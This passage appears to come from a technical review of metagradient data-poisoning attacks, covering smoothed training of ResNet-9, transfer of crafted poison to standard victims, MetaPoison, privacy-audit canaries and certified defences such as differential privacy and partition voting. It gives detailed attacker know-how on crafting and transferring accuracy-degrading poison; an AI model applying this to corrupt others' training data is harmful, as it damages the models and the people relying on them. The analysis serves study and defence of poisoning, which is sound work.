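The grid did not vary the activation function or the pooling, which shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values. Both can introduce kinks. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each group, so the whole gradient jumps from one position to another when a second value overtakes the first. Average pooling avoids this jump because it weights every value equally. Chen and colleagues used average pooling in their ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10.

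Ilyas and Engstrom used log-sum-exp pooling, which lies between the two. Its usual form is

$$\varepsilon \log \sum_i e^{x_i/\varepsilon}$$

and it approaches the maximum as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their setting, and a group of values 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, about 73% of the gradient goes to the largest value and 27% to the next. If the second value overtakes the first, the shares change gradually.

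Chen and colleagues also replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar activation function without a corner. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. GELU's slope rises from about −0.08 at an input of −1 to about 1.08 at 1, and its curvature never exceeds 0.8. A unit can therefore no longer switch on abruptly at one training step instead of the next. Neither network isolates the effect of these changes, because both also differ from the grid in other ways. The network of Ilyas and Engstrom, for example, was 2.5 times the basic width and had a final multiplier of 0.04.

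### The cost in accuracy

Most procedures in the grid reached about 90% to 92% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues found no clear trend linking smoothness to accuracy. The most accurate procedures were not always smooth, but the smoothest were almost as accurate.

The accuracy lost to smoothing looks larger when compared with training tuned for accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom took their basic ResNet-9 from Keller Jordan, who published it with a recipe that reaches 94%. The smoothed network in the poisoning experiment reached 92.4% on clean data, although it had only 40,000 training images. The network of Chen and colleagues averaged 89.88% with all 50,000, which is about 1.7 times as many errors as Jordan's recipe makes. Different architectures and training lengths probably account for some of that gap. Still, a developer competing for the last percentage point would have little reason to adopt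 the smoother settings.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, judges that linear predictions of the effect of training data usually stay accurate only if developers significantly alter the learning algorithm, whereas Engstrom and colleagues call their modifications slight. Both descriptions can be fair. Moving a normalisation layer takes one line of code, but finding a combination of changes that works may take a search like the one above, and the result may no longer be the procedure that anyone wanted to study.

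### Smoother procedures allowed larger rises in loss

To test whether the score predicts an attack's success, Engstrom and colleagues ran metagradient ascent on the validation loss for training procedures with different scores and recorded how much the loss rose. They kept the dataset, the basic ResNet-9 design and the type of metaparameter the same. Higher scores went with larger rises, and the researchers describe the score as a strong predictor. The main text doesn't give the number of procedures compared or a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how many exceptions there might be.

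The rises in loss were small, at most about 0.06. A rise of 0.06 lowers the typical probability the model gives to the correct class (its geometric mean) by about 6%. The full attack did much more damage, lowering the network's accuracy by 14 points, so this comparison may reflect only the early part of an ascent. The comparison also covered only changes to pixels, whereas the full attack changed labels too.

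Step size may also complicate the comparison, because a step that suits the smooth procedures may be too long for the rough ones and make them look worse than they are. Tuning the step size separately for each procedure would make the comparison fairer.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted parts of the loss surface. They changed the 1,000 training images along two directions, trained a model at each point of a grid, and plotted its loss on one test image. They did this for six test images, each time comparing a smooth training procedure with a rough one. The smooth procedure's surfaces were more regular, while the rough procedure's had peaks and dips that would make the gradient misleading. Each plot shows only two of about three million possible directions. The loss on a single image is also likely to be more jagged than the average over thousands that the attack uses, because averaging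 cancels out some of the bumps.

### Better directions, better arithmetic or a more sensitive learner?

The link between smoothness and rising loss could have several causes. Smooth training may give better directions, because the slope remains valid over a whole step. It may also make the metagradient easier to compute accurately, because the long products in the backward calculation no longer overflow or amplify rounding errors. Or the smoother networks may be more sensitive to their data, so that any harmful change, even a crudely chosen one, raises their loss more.

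The surface plots support the explanation based on directions, because they come from ordinary training runs and involve no metagradients. The jaggedness is therefore real, and even a perfectly computed slope would be misleading there. Numerical errors must also matter in the roughest procedures, since REPLAY often gave infinite values for standard training. Misleading slopes and numerical errors are hard to separate because the same long product of derivatives causes both.

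Greater sensitivity is harder to rule out as an explanation. It does not raise the score directly, because if every parameter moved three times as far, the signs and relative weights would stay the same. Chaotic training is also extremely sensitive to tiny changes, yet the procedures with the lowest scores gained the least from ascent. But a network that scatters in random directions after a tiny change may still be hard to make worse through a sustained attempt. A wider network may also memorise distorted or mislabelled images more easily, which could make it both smoother and more vulnerable. Losses are also hard to compare because the final multiplier affects the network's confidence and therefore how much each mistake adds to the loss.

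A crossed experiment would help show whether smooth training improves the search for poison or is more sensitive to poison. An experimenter would craft one set of poison against a smooth procedure and another against a standard one, using the same budget and number of iterations for each. A third set, made without gradients, would contain only random pixels and flipped labels. The experimenter would then train with both procedures on all three sets. If the poison crafted on the smooth procedure did more damage in both, the search that produced it was better. If every set did more damage to the smooth procedure, that procedure is more sensitive. Repeating the search on the standard procedure with 64-bit numbers, which have a much larger range and about nine more digits of precision, would show how much of the search's failure came from arithmetic. Engstrom and colleagues did one part of this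 experiment when they tested their finished poison on a standard procedure.

Another check takes less compute and needs no new poison. Before a signed step of size $\eta$, the metagradient $g$ predicts a rise of $\eta\|g\|_1$, and retraining after the step with the same random choices gives the actual rise. In the earlier two-step example, the predicted rise was 0.086 and the actual rise was 0.085, so the ratio of actual to predicted was 0.99. If smoothness helps by giving better directions, this ratio should approach 1 as the score increases. If smoother networks are only more sensitive, both rises should increase in proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged.

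### An early test with a smoothed hinge loss

Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that smoothing can correct a misleading gradient. They trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. This loss consists of two straight lines that meet at $s = 1$. For each of the 100 training images with the most influence on a misclassified test image, they retrained the model without that image. Influence functions greatly overestimated the resulting changes in loss.

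The inverse-Hessian formula divides by the curvature of the training loss, which represents the resistance of the remaining data to a change in the model. Straight lines have no curvature, so the only curvature left in the formula was 0.01, from a small penalty on large weights. Dividing by such a small number made the formula predict that the model would move much further than it did.

Koh and Liang then used a rounded version of the hinge in the calculation:

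$$t \log\!\big(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\big)$$

The rounded curve again uses the log-sum-exp formula, applied here to 0 and $1-s$. With $t = 0.001$, it is almost indistinguishable from the original, but the predicted changes now had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. With $t = 0.1$, the correlation was still 0.91.

They smoothed the hinge only when calculating the predictions. They still trained the support vector machine with the ordinary hinge, and the predictions matched its behaviour. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the solution already responded steadily to changes in the data, and only the formula for predicting that response needed fixing. In chaotic training, the response itself is erratic, so smoothing the formula would not help, and Engstrom and colleagues had to change the training procedure.

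### Predicting what happens when data disappear

The tests by Ilyas and Engstrom provide the best evidence that metagradients are accurate for smoothed deep networks. Their method, MAGIC, gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes the metagradient with respect to the weights. To predict the result of removing a set of examples, it subtracts their slopes from the original loss:

$$\hat f(S) = f - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

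On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between these predictions and the results of retraining averaged 0.96 over 50 test images. The predictions were also roughly the right size, while those of the older methods had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97 on 32 test questions, but this was for fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model.

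Chen and colleagues, who include Ilyas, repeated the test on a larger scale. They used ten random seeds to train their ResNet-9, 500 test images, and 300 retrained models for each share of removed data.

| Model | 1% of data removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Small language model, fine-tuned on children's stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The image classifier's correlation dropped noticeably as the change to the data grew. A correlation of 0.778 means that the prediction accounts for about 61% of the variation in the ranks. Fine-tuning was much more predictable, perhaps because it started from a trained model and took only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, while the image classifier was trained from scratch for 2,000 steps.

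These experiments show that smoothed networks can have accurate metagradients, but they include no rough networks for comparison. Lee and colleagues' work on an arithmetic model comes closer to a comparison. Their scores for the full run were almost useless, but in a larger model with 152 million parameters, they predicted well over 100-step stretches started from saved checkpoints. The median correlation was at least 0.99 in three of the four stretches and at least 0.86 in the other, which began just as the model was starting to solve the problems. The full run used the same software and general method, so a programming error is unlikely to explain its failure.

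Removing a random 1% of the data is also a gentler test than poisoning, because the effects of randomly chosen examples partly cancel out, while a poisoner pushes all the chosen images towards the same goal. Gunn similarly objects that random removals may not represent cases such as deleting many closely related examples. Gunn instead proposes keeping higher-order terms as well as the slope, assuming that these terms shrink quickly. The assumption held in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. This method accounts for curvature, which linear prediction leaves out, and more computation can reduce its error.

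An accurate prediction for one run may also be useless for another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. If the pixel slopes of an image classifier varied as much between runs, averaging over fresh random choices would leave the attacker with very little signal. The attack's success on newly initialised networks suggests that many runs shared at least some of the useful directions.

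### A small constant inside Adam

Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, which needs a smoothing change of its own. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Its update, leaving out weight decay, is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t + \varepsilon_{\text{root}}} + \varepsilon}$$

The ordinary $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, but the square root of $v$ still has an infinite slope at $v = 0$, which the backward calculation encounters when a parameter has received no gradient. A positive $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ keeps that slope finite. For example, a value of $10^{-6}$ limits it to 500.

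The $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ term also affects training. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so without it a parameter with a tiny but steady gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The table gives the step as a multiple of the learning rate, ignoring the ordinary $\varepsilon$.

| Steady gradient | $\varepsilon_{\text{root}} = 0$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
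| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 0.00000001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |

A slight edit to the data could turn the smallest of these gradients negative. With no extra term, the parameter would then take a full step in the opposite direction. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-6}$, it hardly moves whether the gradient is positive or negative, while the parameter with the largest gradient trains normally. At $10^{-2}$, however, the parameter with the middle gradient hardly moves either. When Lee and colleagues increased the damping in their smaller model, it solved none of the 200 held-out arithmetic problems, compared with 189 in the reference run.

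The right value of $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ depends on the scale of the gradients. If a program divides the loss by 1,000, $v$ shrinks by a factor of a million, and $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ must shrink equally to have the same effect. This may partly explain why the published values differ so much. Engstrom and colleagues used $10^{-17}$ for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and $10^{-7}$ for fine-tuning Gemma-2B. Ilyas and Engstrom used $10^{-6}$ for Gemma-2B and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2, an older language model.

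In the Gemma-2B experiments, Engstrom and colleagues used the smoothness score to choose the learning rate and $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ together. A much larger $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ made training rough again, which is surprising because a larger value only shortens the steps. A much lower or much higher learning rate also made training rough. One possible explanation is that early training is the roughest part, and short steps keep the model there longer. Consistent with this, Ilyas and Engstrom report that training a model for a few hundred steps first, and treating the result as the starting point, was enough to make the rest of training smooth. Metagradients computed this way leave out the data's effect during those first steps. For the CIFAR-10 attack, 300 steps would be about two of the 18 epochs, and every poisoned image would still appear in the other 16.

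## Poisoning a training procedure the attacker does not control

An attacker who only supplies data cannot make training smoother, because the developer chooses the network, the optimiser and the learning rate. The developer usually has no reason to care about smoothness. Standard training often gives infinite or useless metagradients, so a developer who uses a standard recipe might seem safe from this attack.

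Engstrom and colleagues tested this by moving finished poison from one training procedure to another. They optimised the 1,000 images against a surrogate, the smoothed ResNet-9, and then put them into the training set of the victim, a standard version of the network without the smoothing changes.

| Procedure | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy with poison | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed surrogate | 92.4% | about 78% | about 14 |
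| Standard victim | 92.8% | 82.6% | 10.2 |

The poison kept about 70% of its effect. The standard network's errors on the 10,000 test images rose from about 720 to 1,740. This is a drop in accuracy of about 10 percentage points, four times the 2.5% share of the data that the attacker controlled. The attack can therefore do serious damage even when the victim's training is not smooth.

The four points may be missing because some of the poison exploits features of the smoothed network that the standard one lacks, or because the standard network is harder to poison. A successful direct attack on the standard network would help settle this, but useful metagradients are hard to get for that attack.

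### Searching on one function and attacking another

The attacker needs derivatives to find the poison, but the victim only trains on it. The damage depends on the victim's validation loss after training on the poisoned data, not on the slope of the loss at that point.

The rippled line from earlier, $f(z) = z + 0.1\sin(100z)$, shows how this can work. Following its exact slope from $z = 0.03$ led the attacker the wrong way. Suppose the attacker instead uses the straight line $g(z) = z$ as a surrogate. Its slope is always 1, so seven steps of 0.5 take $z$ to 3.53, which raises $f$ from 0.04 to 3.62. The attacker does this without smoothing $f$ or differentiating it.

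More generally, suppose the surrogate's loss $g$ and the victim's loss $f$ never differ by more than $d$. If the attacker moves the poison from $z$ to $z'$, then

$$f(z') - f(z) \;\ge\; g(z') - g(z) - 2d$$

In the example, $d = 0.1$ and $g$ rises by 3.5, so $f$ must rise by at least 3.3. The bound does not limit the slope of $f$, so $f$ can be arbitrarily steep and jagged.

The attacker needs the two procedures to respond similarly to large changes in the data, even if they respond differently to tiny ones. This is plausible for two versions of the same network that reach almost the same accuracy on the same images. It becomes less plausible the more the victim's network and training settings differ from the surrogate's.

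### Defences that only hide the gradient

A similar problem had already arisen with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify them. Attackers usually find them by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so a model with useless gradients can look robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on useless gradients. They broke six of those completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's own paper had set for the attacker.

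They describe three ways a gradient can become useless, all of which have counterparts in training. It may be missing or wrong because an operation is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. It may depend on random choices. Or it may explode or vanish because the defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next pass, much as each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

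Some of the remedies also resemble what a poisoner does. Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over the random choices. The poisoning attack does this gradually by drawing a new initialisation and data order in every iteration. For a non-differentiable component, they ran the real component forwards and used a smooth approximation only to compute derivatives, as Koh and Liang did with their rounded hinge loss.

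The CIFAR-10 attack replaces the standard procedure with the smoothed one in both the forward and backward passes, so the attacker never runs the victim's training during the search. Against some of the defences at ICLR, replacing both passes was many times less effective than replacing only the backward pass, or failed altogether. A poisoner might therefore do better by running the victim's real training forwards and smoothing only the derivatives, though no one appears to have tried this. Smoothing the kinks would not, however, stop the derivatives from growing over thousands of steps.

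Failing to find poison with a procedure's own gradients is poor evidence that harmful poison does not exist, and the comparison holds in this important respect. A check that Athalye and colleagues recommend would make it stronger. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so if an attack that ignores the model's gradients does better than one that uses them, those gradients are probably misleading. For poisoning, the check would be to attack the standard ResNet-9 directly, with the same budget and number of iterations, and compare the damage with the 10.2 points from transferred poison. The rises in loss from the earlier comparison of rough and smooth procedures were too small to settle this.

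No one has tested whether a developer could defend against poisoning by deliberately making training rough. Adversarial examples target a finished model, so a defence that only disrupts the gradient calculation leaves the model's mistakes in place. Making training chaotic, however, changes the resulting model. This could weaken the poison as well as make it harder for the attacker to find, or it could make the model more fragile.

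### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines whether an attack carries over from one model to another, for both adversarial examples and accuracy-degrading poison. Their analysis assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the attacker's step. Let $g$ now be the victim's metagradient and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. An attacker who moves the poison a distance $r$ along $\hat g$ raises the victim's validation loss by about

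$$r\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} \;=\; r\,\|g\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two metagradients. An attacker who knew the victim exactly would achieve $r\|g\|$. The size of the victim's gradient therefore sets the most that a step can gain, and the alignment $\cos\varphi$ gives the fraction that the surrogate captures. At an angle of 45 degrees, the attacker gets 71% of the possible rise.

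The CIFAR-10 attack uses only the signs of the slopes, so the fraction is calculated differently. Here $p$ is the share of the victim's total slope, summed in absolute value, that comes from numbers whose slopes have the same sign for surrogate and victim. The attacker captures a fraction $2p - 1$ of the possible rise, so the step achieves 70% of what a direct attack would when $p$ is 85%, and nothing when $p$ is 50%.

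Demontis and colleagues also measure how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on different samples from the same source. If it varies a lot, poison that is optimal for one surrogate may be far from optimal for another, or for the victim. Metasmoothness, by contrast, compares training runs that differ only in the poison.

The linear formula can fail badly when the victim is rough. On the rippled line at $z = 0.03$, the victim's slope is −8.9 and the surrogate's is 1. The formula therefore predicts that a step of 0.5 along the surrogate's slope will lower the victim's loss by 4.45, but the step raises it by 0.53. To predict transfer to a standard network, an attacker would need to compare how the two losses change over a whole step or more, because their exact gradients at one point could be misleading.

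### Experiments with small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. They trained on 500 images, used 1,000 validation images to compute the attack, and measured the damage on another 1,000. They added up to 125 poisoned images, a fifth of the final training set, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

The surrogates were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression. Each was trained with both strong and weak regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple. The victims also included random forests, fully connected networks and a convolutional network. Neural networks were not used as surrogates because finding efficient attacks that degrade their accuracy was still an open problem.

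When the attacker knew the victim exactly, weakly regularised models had larger gradients and suffered more damage than strongly regularised models of the same type. In transferred attacks, gradient alignment correlated with how much of the direct attack's effect survived. The best surrogate was usually regularised about as strongly as the victim. Variability mattered less than alignment, and among the support vector machines the more variable surrogates transferred better. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the poisoning loss being fairly stable for most of these classifiers. Deep networks trained from scratch are often much less stable, so variability may matter more for them.

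Transferred poison sometimes did more damage than poison optimised directly on the victim. The researchers suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better peak of the victim's loss. The CIFAR-10 attack relies on the same idea, but every change that makes the surrogate smoother may also make it less like the victim and reduce alignment.

Random forests resisted the poison well, and so did neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates, possibly because these flexible models can memorise a few strange digits without changing how they classify the others. The researchers repeated the study on photographs of six famous people, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. The main findings held, but strongly and weakly regularised surrogates no longer differed significantly in how well their poison transferred (p-values between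 0.11 and 0.75).

### MetaPoison and unfamiliar networks

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) used a targeted, clean-label attack to extend transfer to deep networks trained from scratch. For example, the researchers slightly altered photographs of dogs so that a network trained on them would classify one particular bird as a dog.

Poison optimised on a single network worked for that network at that stage of training but failed on newly initialised ones. The attack therefore uses 24 networks at once, each at a different epoch. For every update to the poison, it takes two training steps from each network's current state, differentiates the target image's loss back through those steps, and averages the 24 resulting gradients. The networks then train for another epoch on clean data. Any network that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random parameters. In one comparison,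 keeping the original initial parameters throughout lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%.

The CIFAR-10 attack, by contrast, uses one network per iteration and differentiates through that network's whole training run. Huang and colleagues argue that looking only two steps ahead keeps the poison from overfitting to one training run and numerical errors from building up. Their surrogates were at most about 24 epochs into training, yet the poison worked on victims trained for 200 epochs.

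They tested whether the poison transfers between networks by using one network to find it, then training a different network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. The table gives the share of victim networks that misclassified the target as the attacker intended.

| Network used to make the poison | Victim: ConvNetBN | Victim: ResNet-20 | Victim: VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN (6 layers) | 90% | 48% | 87% |
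| ResNet-20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG-13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Poison images made with either of the other networks worked well against VGG-13, but images optimised against VGG-13 itself worked only about half the time, so an attacker who knew the victim's network would have done worse than one who guessed wrong. Athalye and colleagues describe this pattern as a warning sign, and it suggests that VGG-13's own gradients were a poor guide for the attack. Batch normalisation may help the search, and Huang and colleagues point out that VGG-13 was the only one of the three networks without it.

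Changes to the training settings weakened the attack less. Poison made for ConvNetBN succeeded 95% of the time under the original settings. With other learning rates and batch sizes, including a learning rate ten times lower, the success rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Random crops and flips reduced it the most, to 76%.

Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users could not see its network or training method. They made the poison on ResNet-20. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time, but the exact rate is uncertain because they trained only 20 models, two for each of ten target birds.

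All of these attacks tried to change the classification of a single image. When the researchers used the method to lower accuracy on all images, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points. The single-image attacks transferred well, which is encouraging for an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, but this does not show how well that harder attack would transfer.

### Images optimised for privacy audits

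The best evidence that full metagradients can transfer to very different training comes from *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used them to test differentially private training rather than to poison a model. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model, usually by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise at every step. A privacy parameter describes the promised protection, and lower values mean stronger privacy.

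To check the promise, an auditor prepares 1,000 special images, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the training set. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, based on the model's loss on each. If the true privacy parameter is $q$, a guess is right with probability at most about $e^q/(1+e^q)$. The auditor can therefore compute a lower bound on $q$ from the number of correct guesses, and canaries that let the auditor guess correctly more often give a higher bound.

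A good canary has a low loss if the model trained on it and a high loss otherwise. Boglioni and colleagues used REPLAY to optimise the canaries' pixels to increase this difference, with a ResNet-9 and non-private training. In each of 500 iterations, they split the canaries at random, trained a new network on one half together with the normal data, and updated all the canaries. This took 96 to 120 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about 12 to 14 minutes per iteration. At that rate, a hundred-iteration poisoning attack with a similar network and number of images would take roughly a day.

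They then used the finished canaries to audit larger, privately trained networks. The table gives the average bound over five runs on CIFAR-10 at a privacy parameter of 8, using the auditing procedure that gave the higher bounds for these canaries. The fine-tuned networks were first trained without privacy on other images.

| Audited network | Metagradient canaries | Gradient-norm canaries | Random training images |
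|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 0.732 | 0.970 | 0.405 |
| Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | 1.207 | 1.793 | 0.687 |
| Small vision transformer, from scratch | 0.712 | 0.502 | 0.093 |
| Small vision transformer, fine-tuned | 1.742 | 0.205 | 0.288 |

A bound of 0.405 corresponds to guesses that are right about 60% of the time, and 0.732 to about 68%. The metagradient canaries beat random images on every network, including a transformer, whose architecture has little in common with ResNet-9. Their effect persisted with capped gradients and some added noise, but at a privacy parameter of 1 they showed no advantage on a Wide ResNet trained from scratch.

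The gradient-norm canaries came from a simpler method that a reviewer suggested. It takes one trained ResNet-9 and adjusts the images to make the gradient of their loss as large as possible, without differentiating through training. These canaries did better than the metagradient ones on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNets but worse on the transformers and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Metagradients are not always the best way to find influential images, even when the attacker has enough compute to use them.

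An image with a large gradient changes the model a lot, which may be enough for the model to memorise it. Poison meant to lower accuracy has to change the model in a direction that spoils its predictions on other images. The canaries show that optimised pixels can keep their influence under a training procedure they were not optimised for. But they were never meant to lower accuracy, and Boglioni and colleagues report that a Wide ResNet trained without privacy had about the same accuracy with every type of canary.

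Language models provide some evidence about transfer from small models to large ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ranked training examples by their influence on a model with about a billion parameters, then used the ranking to choose which examples to rewrite before training three other models. The ranking remained useful for much larger models and for models from other families. Rewriting the examples it selected had a stronger or weaker effect than using the target model's own ranking, depending on the model and the stage of training. Choosing whole examples is coarser than choosing pixel values, so pixel values may transfer less well.

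### What the attacker would still have to guess

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows how the victim will train. This assumption matters because the success of poisoning attacks is highly sensitive to the test setup, as Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that many attacks weaken when the victim's network, optimiser or data augmentation differs from that of the original experiment.

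The CIFAR-10 transfer test changed only the features that made training smooth. For accuracy-degrading poison made with metagradients, several other assumptions remain untested:

- The attacker knew the victim's other 39,000 training images. An outsider might have only a similar collection. Demontis and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred from surrogates trained on different images, even with a fifth of the data, but they tested this only for changes to a finished model's inputs.
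- The victim used a closely related ResNet-9. Nobody has reported how much accuracy a wider residual network, a transformer or a commercial service would lose.
- The attacker could plan for a known training schedule. A victim who trains for 200 epochs instead of 12 or 18, or who uses another optimiser or stronger augmentation, might forget the poison or memorise it harmlessly.
- The victim trained on all 1,000 poisoned images. A real dataset might include only some of them. In one MetaPoison experiment, 500 images drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 optimised together, but that was for a single target.
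- The victim accepted labels that could be mixtures of several classes. Most image collections store one class per picture, so an outsider might have to round each label to its most likely class, and the effect of that rounding on the damage is unknown.

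## What limits the damage, and what a defender can do

A developer cannot rely on rough training for protection, because it makes harmful datasets harder to find by gradient ascent but does not eliminate them. The damage depends on sensitivity, which is how much the trained model changes when its data change. A training procedure can be smooth or sensitive without being both.

### Smoothness and sensitivity

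Sensitivity depends on the first derivative of $f$, and smoothness depends on the second. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$ in absolute value, an attacker who moves $z$ a distance $r$ can raise $f$ by at most $Lr$, even if the slope varies erratically. The table compares four simple functions for an attacker who starts at $z = 0$ and can move as far as $z = 1$.

| $f(z)$ | Steepest slope | Sharpest curvature | Largest possible rise |
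|---|---|---|---|
| $2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1000z$ | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-6}\sin(10^4 z)$ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.000001 |
| $z + 0.1\sin(100z)$ | 11 | 1,000 | 1.06 |

Any attacker can raise the steep line but none can raise the constant, even though the two are equally smooth. The tiny wiggle changes direction about 3,200 times between 0 and 1, so its gradient is a poor guide, but even an attacker who found the highest peak would gain almost nothing. The rippled line has the sharpest curvature of the four, but an attacker who ignores the ripple can still raise it by about 1.

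The worst-case damage is the most harm the attacker could do with any poisoned data they are able to use, and smoothness affects how easily they find that data. Smooth training therefore need not be more vulnerable in the worst case. For example, averaging a function over nearby points makes it smoother but cannot raise its maximum, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. The changes to ResNet-9 were not such averages, so they may have raised or lowered the worst-case damage.

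Smoothness could even help a defender. If $f$ is $\beta$-smooth, then

$$f(z+s) \le f(z) + \nabla f(z)\cdot s + \frac{\beta}{2}\|s\|^2$$

A developer who knew $\beta$ could use one metagradient to calculate an upper bound on the damage from any possible poison, but the smoothness score does not provide a value of $\beta$. The CIFAR-10 attacker can change about three million pixel values by up to 1 each, so $\|s\|^2$ can reach about three million. Even if $\beta$ were one in a million, the bound would still allow the loss to rise by 1.5 from curvature alone.

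### Differential privacy and groups of poisoned examples

Differentially private training limits sensitivity by design. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one example, and let $S$ be any set of possible trained models. With privacy parameter $q$, the definition requires

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{q}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S]$$

An attacker who changes $k$ examples could change them one at a time, going from the clean set $D_0$ through $D_1, D_2$ and so on to the poisoned set $D_k$. Each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^q$, so

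$$P[\mathcal{A}(D_k) \in S] \le e^{kq}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D_0) \in S]$$

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), Ma, Zhu and Hsu derived a limit on an attacker's success from this group bound. The expected value of a non-negative loss $C$ is $\int_0^\infty P(C > a)\,da$. The bound applies to each probability inside the integral, so the poison can multiply the expected loss by at most $e^{kq}$.

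Suppose a private network had the same clean error rate as the smoothed ResNet-9, 7.6%. At $q = 1$, the bound allows an expected error rate of 56% after two poisoned images and more than 100% after three. For 1,000 images the factor is $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, so the guarantee is useless. Applying the bound to accuracy instead of error guarantees only about $10^{-434}$. To keep the guaranteed error rate below 22%, the level the attack caused, $q$ would have to be about 0.001. The noise this requires would probably prevent the network from learning much.

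Deep networks usually get a weaker guarantee, which lets the inequality fail by a small probability $\delta$. DP-SGD, which uses the capped gradients and added noise mentioned earlier, has a guarantee of this form. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as the most prominent private training method. Over $k$ changes, the failures add up to $\delta(e^{kq}-1)/(e^q-1)$. With $q = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this sum passes 1 at the thirteenth poisoned image.

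A defence can still work when its guarantee is vacuous. When Ma and colleagues attacked simple private learners by gradient descent on the training data, the learners resisted better than the theory guaranteed, though the attacks succeeded once enough examples could be poisoned. The weak results of the optimised canaries under strong privacy are further evidence that a defence can do better than its guarantee.

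A tighter analysis can extend the guarantee to more poisoned images, but still far fewer than the metagradient attack used. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses all the attacker's changes together instead of multiplying bounds for single examples. Many models trained with differential privacy vote on each prediction. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used DP-SGD for eight epochs to fine-tune a ResNet-18 pretrained on a larger image collection. Their Gaussian approximation implies that each added or removed image shifts the outcome by about 0.048 standard deviations. If 99.9% of the models agree on a prediction, the guarantee should therefore hold for about 65 additions or removals. Replacing an image counts as one of each, so the guarantee covers about 32 replacements among 50,000 images, compared with 1,000 among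 40,000 in the metagradient attack.

### Voting among separately trained models

The same study examines Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. An altered image can change only one model's vote, which narrows the winning class's lead by two if the vote moves from that class to the runner-up.

The researchers split CIFAR-10 into 100 parts, so even a unanimous prediction is guaranteed to withstand at most 49 altered images. To withstand 1,000, a prediction would need a lead of more than 2,000 votes. A developer with 40,000 images would have to train at least 2,001 models on about 20 images each, and all of them would have to agree.

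Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, get closer to the CIFAR-10 budget by training each voter on a small random sample with added noise. Each sample leaves out most of the poisoned images, and the noise blurs the changes to the others. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they guaranteed correct answers for more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training images poisoned.

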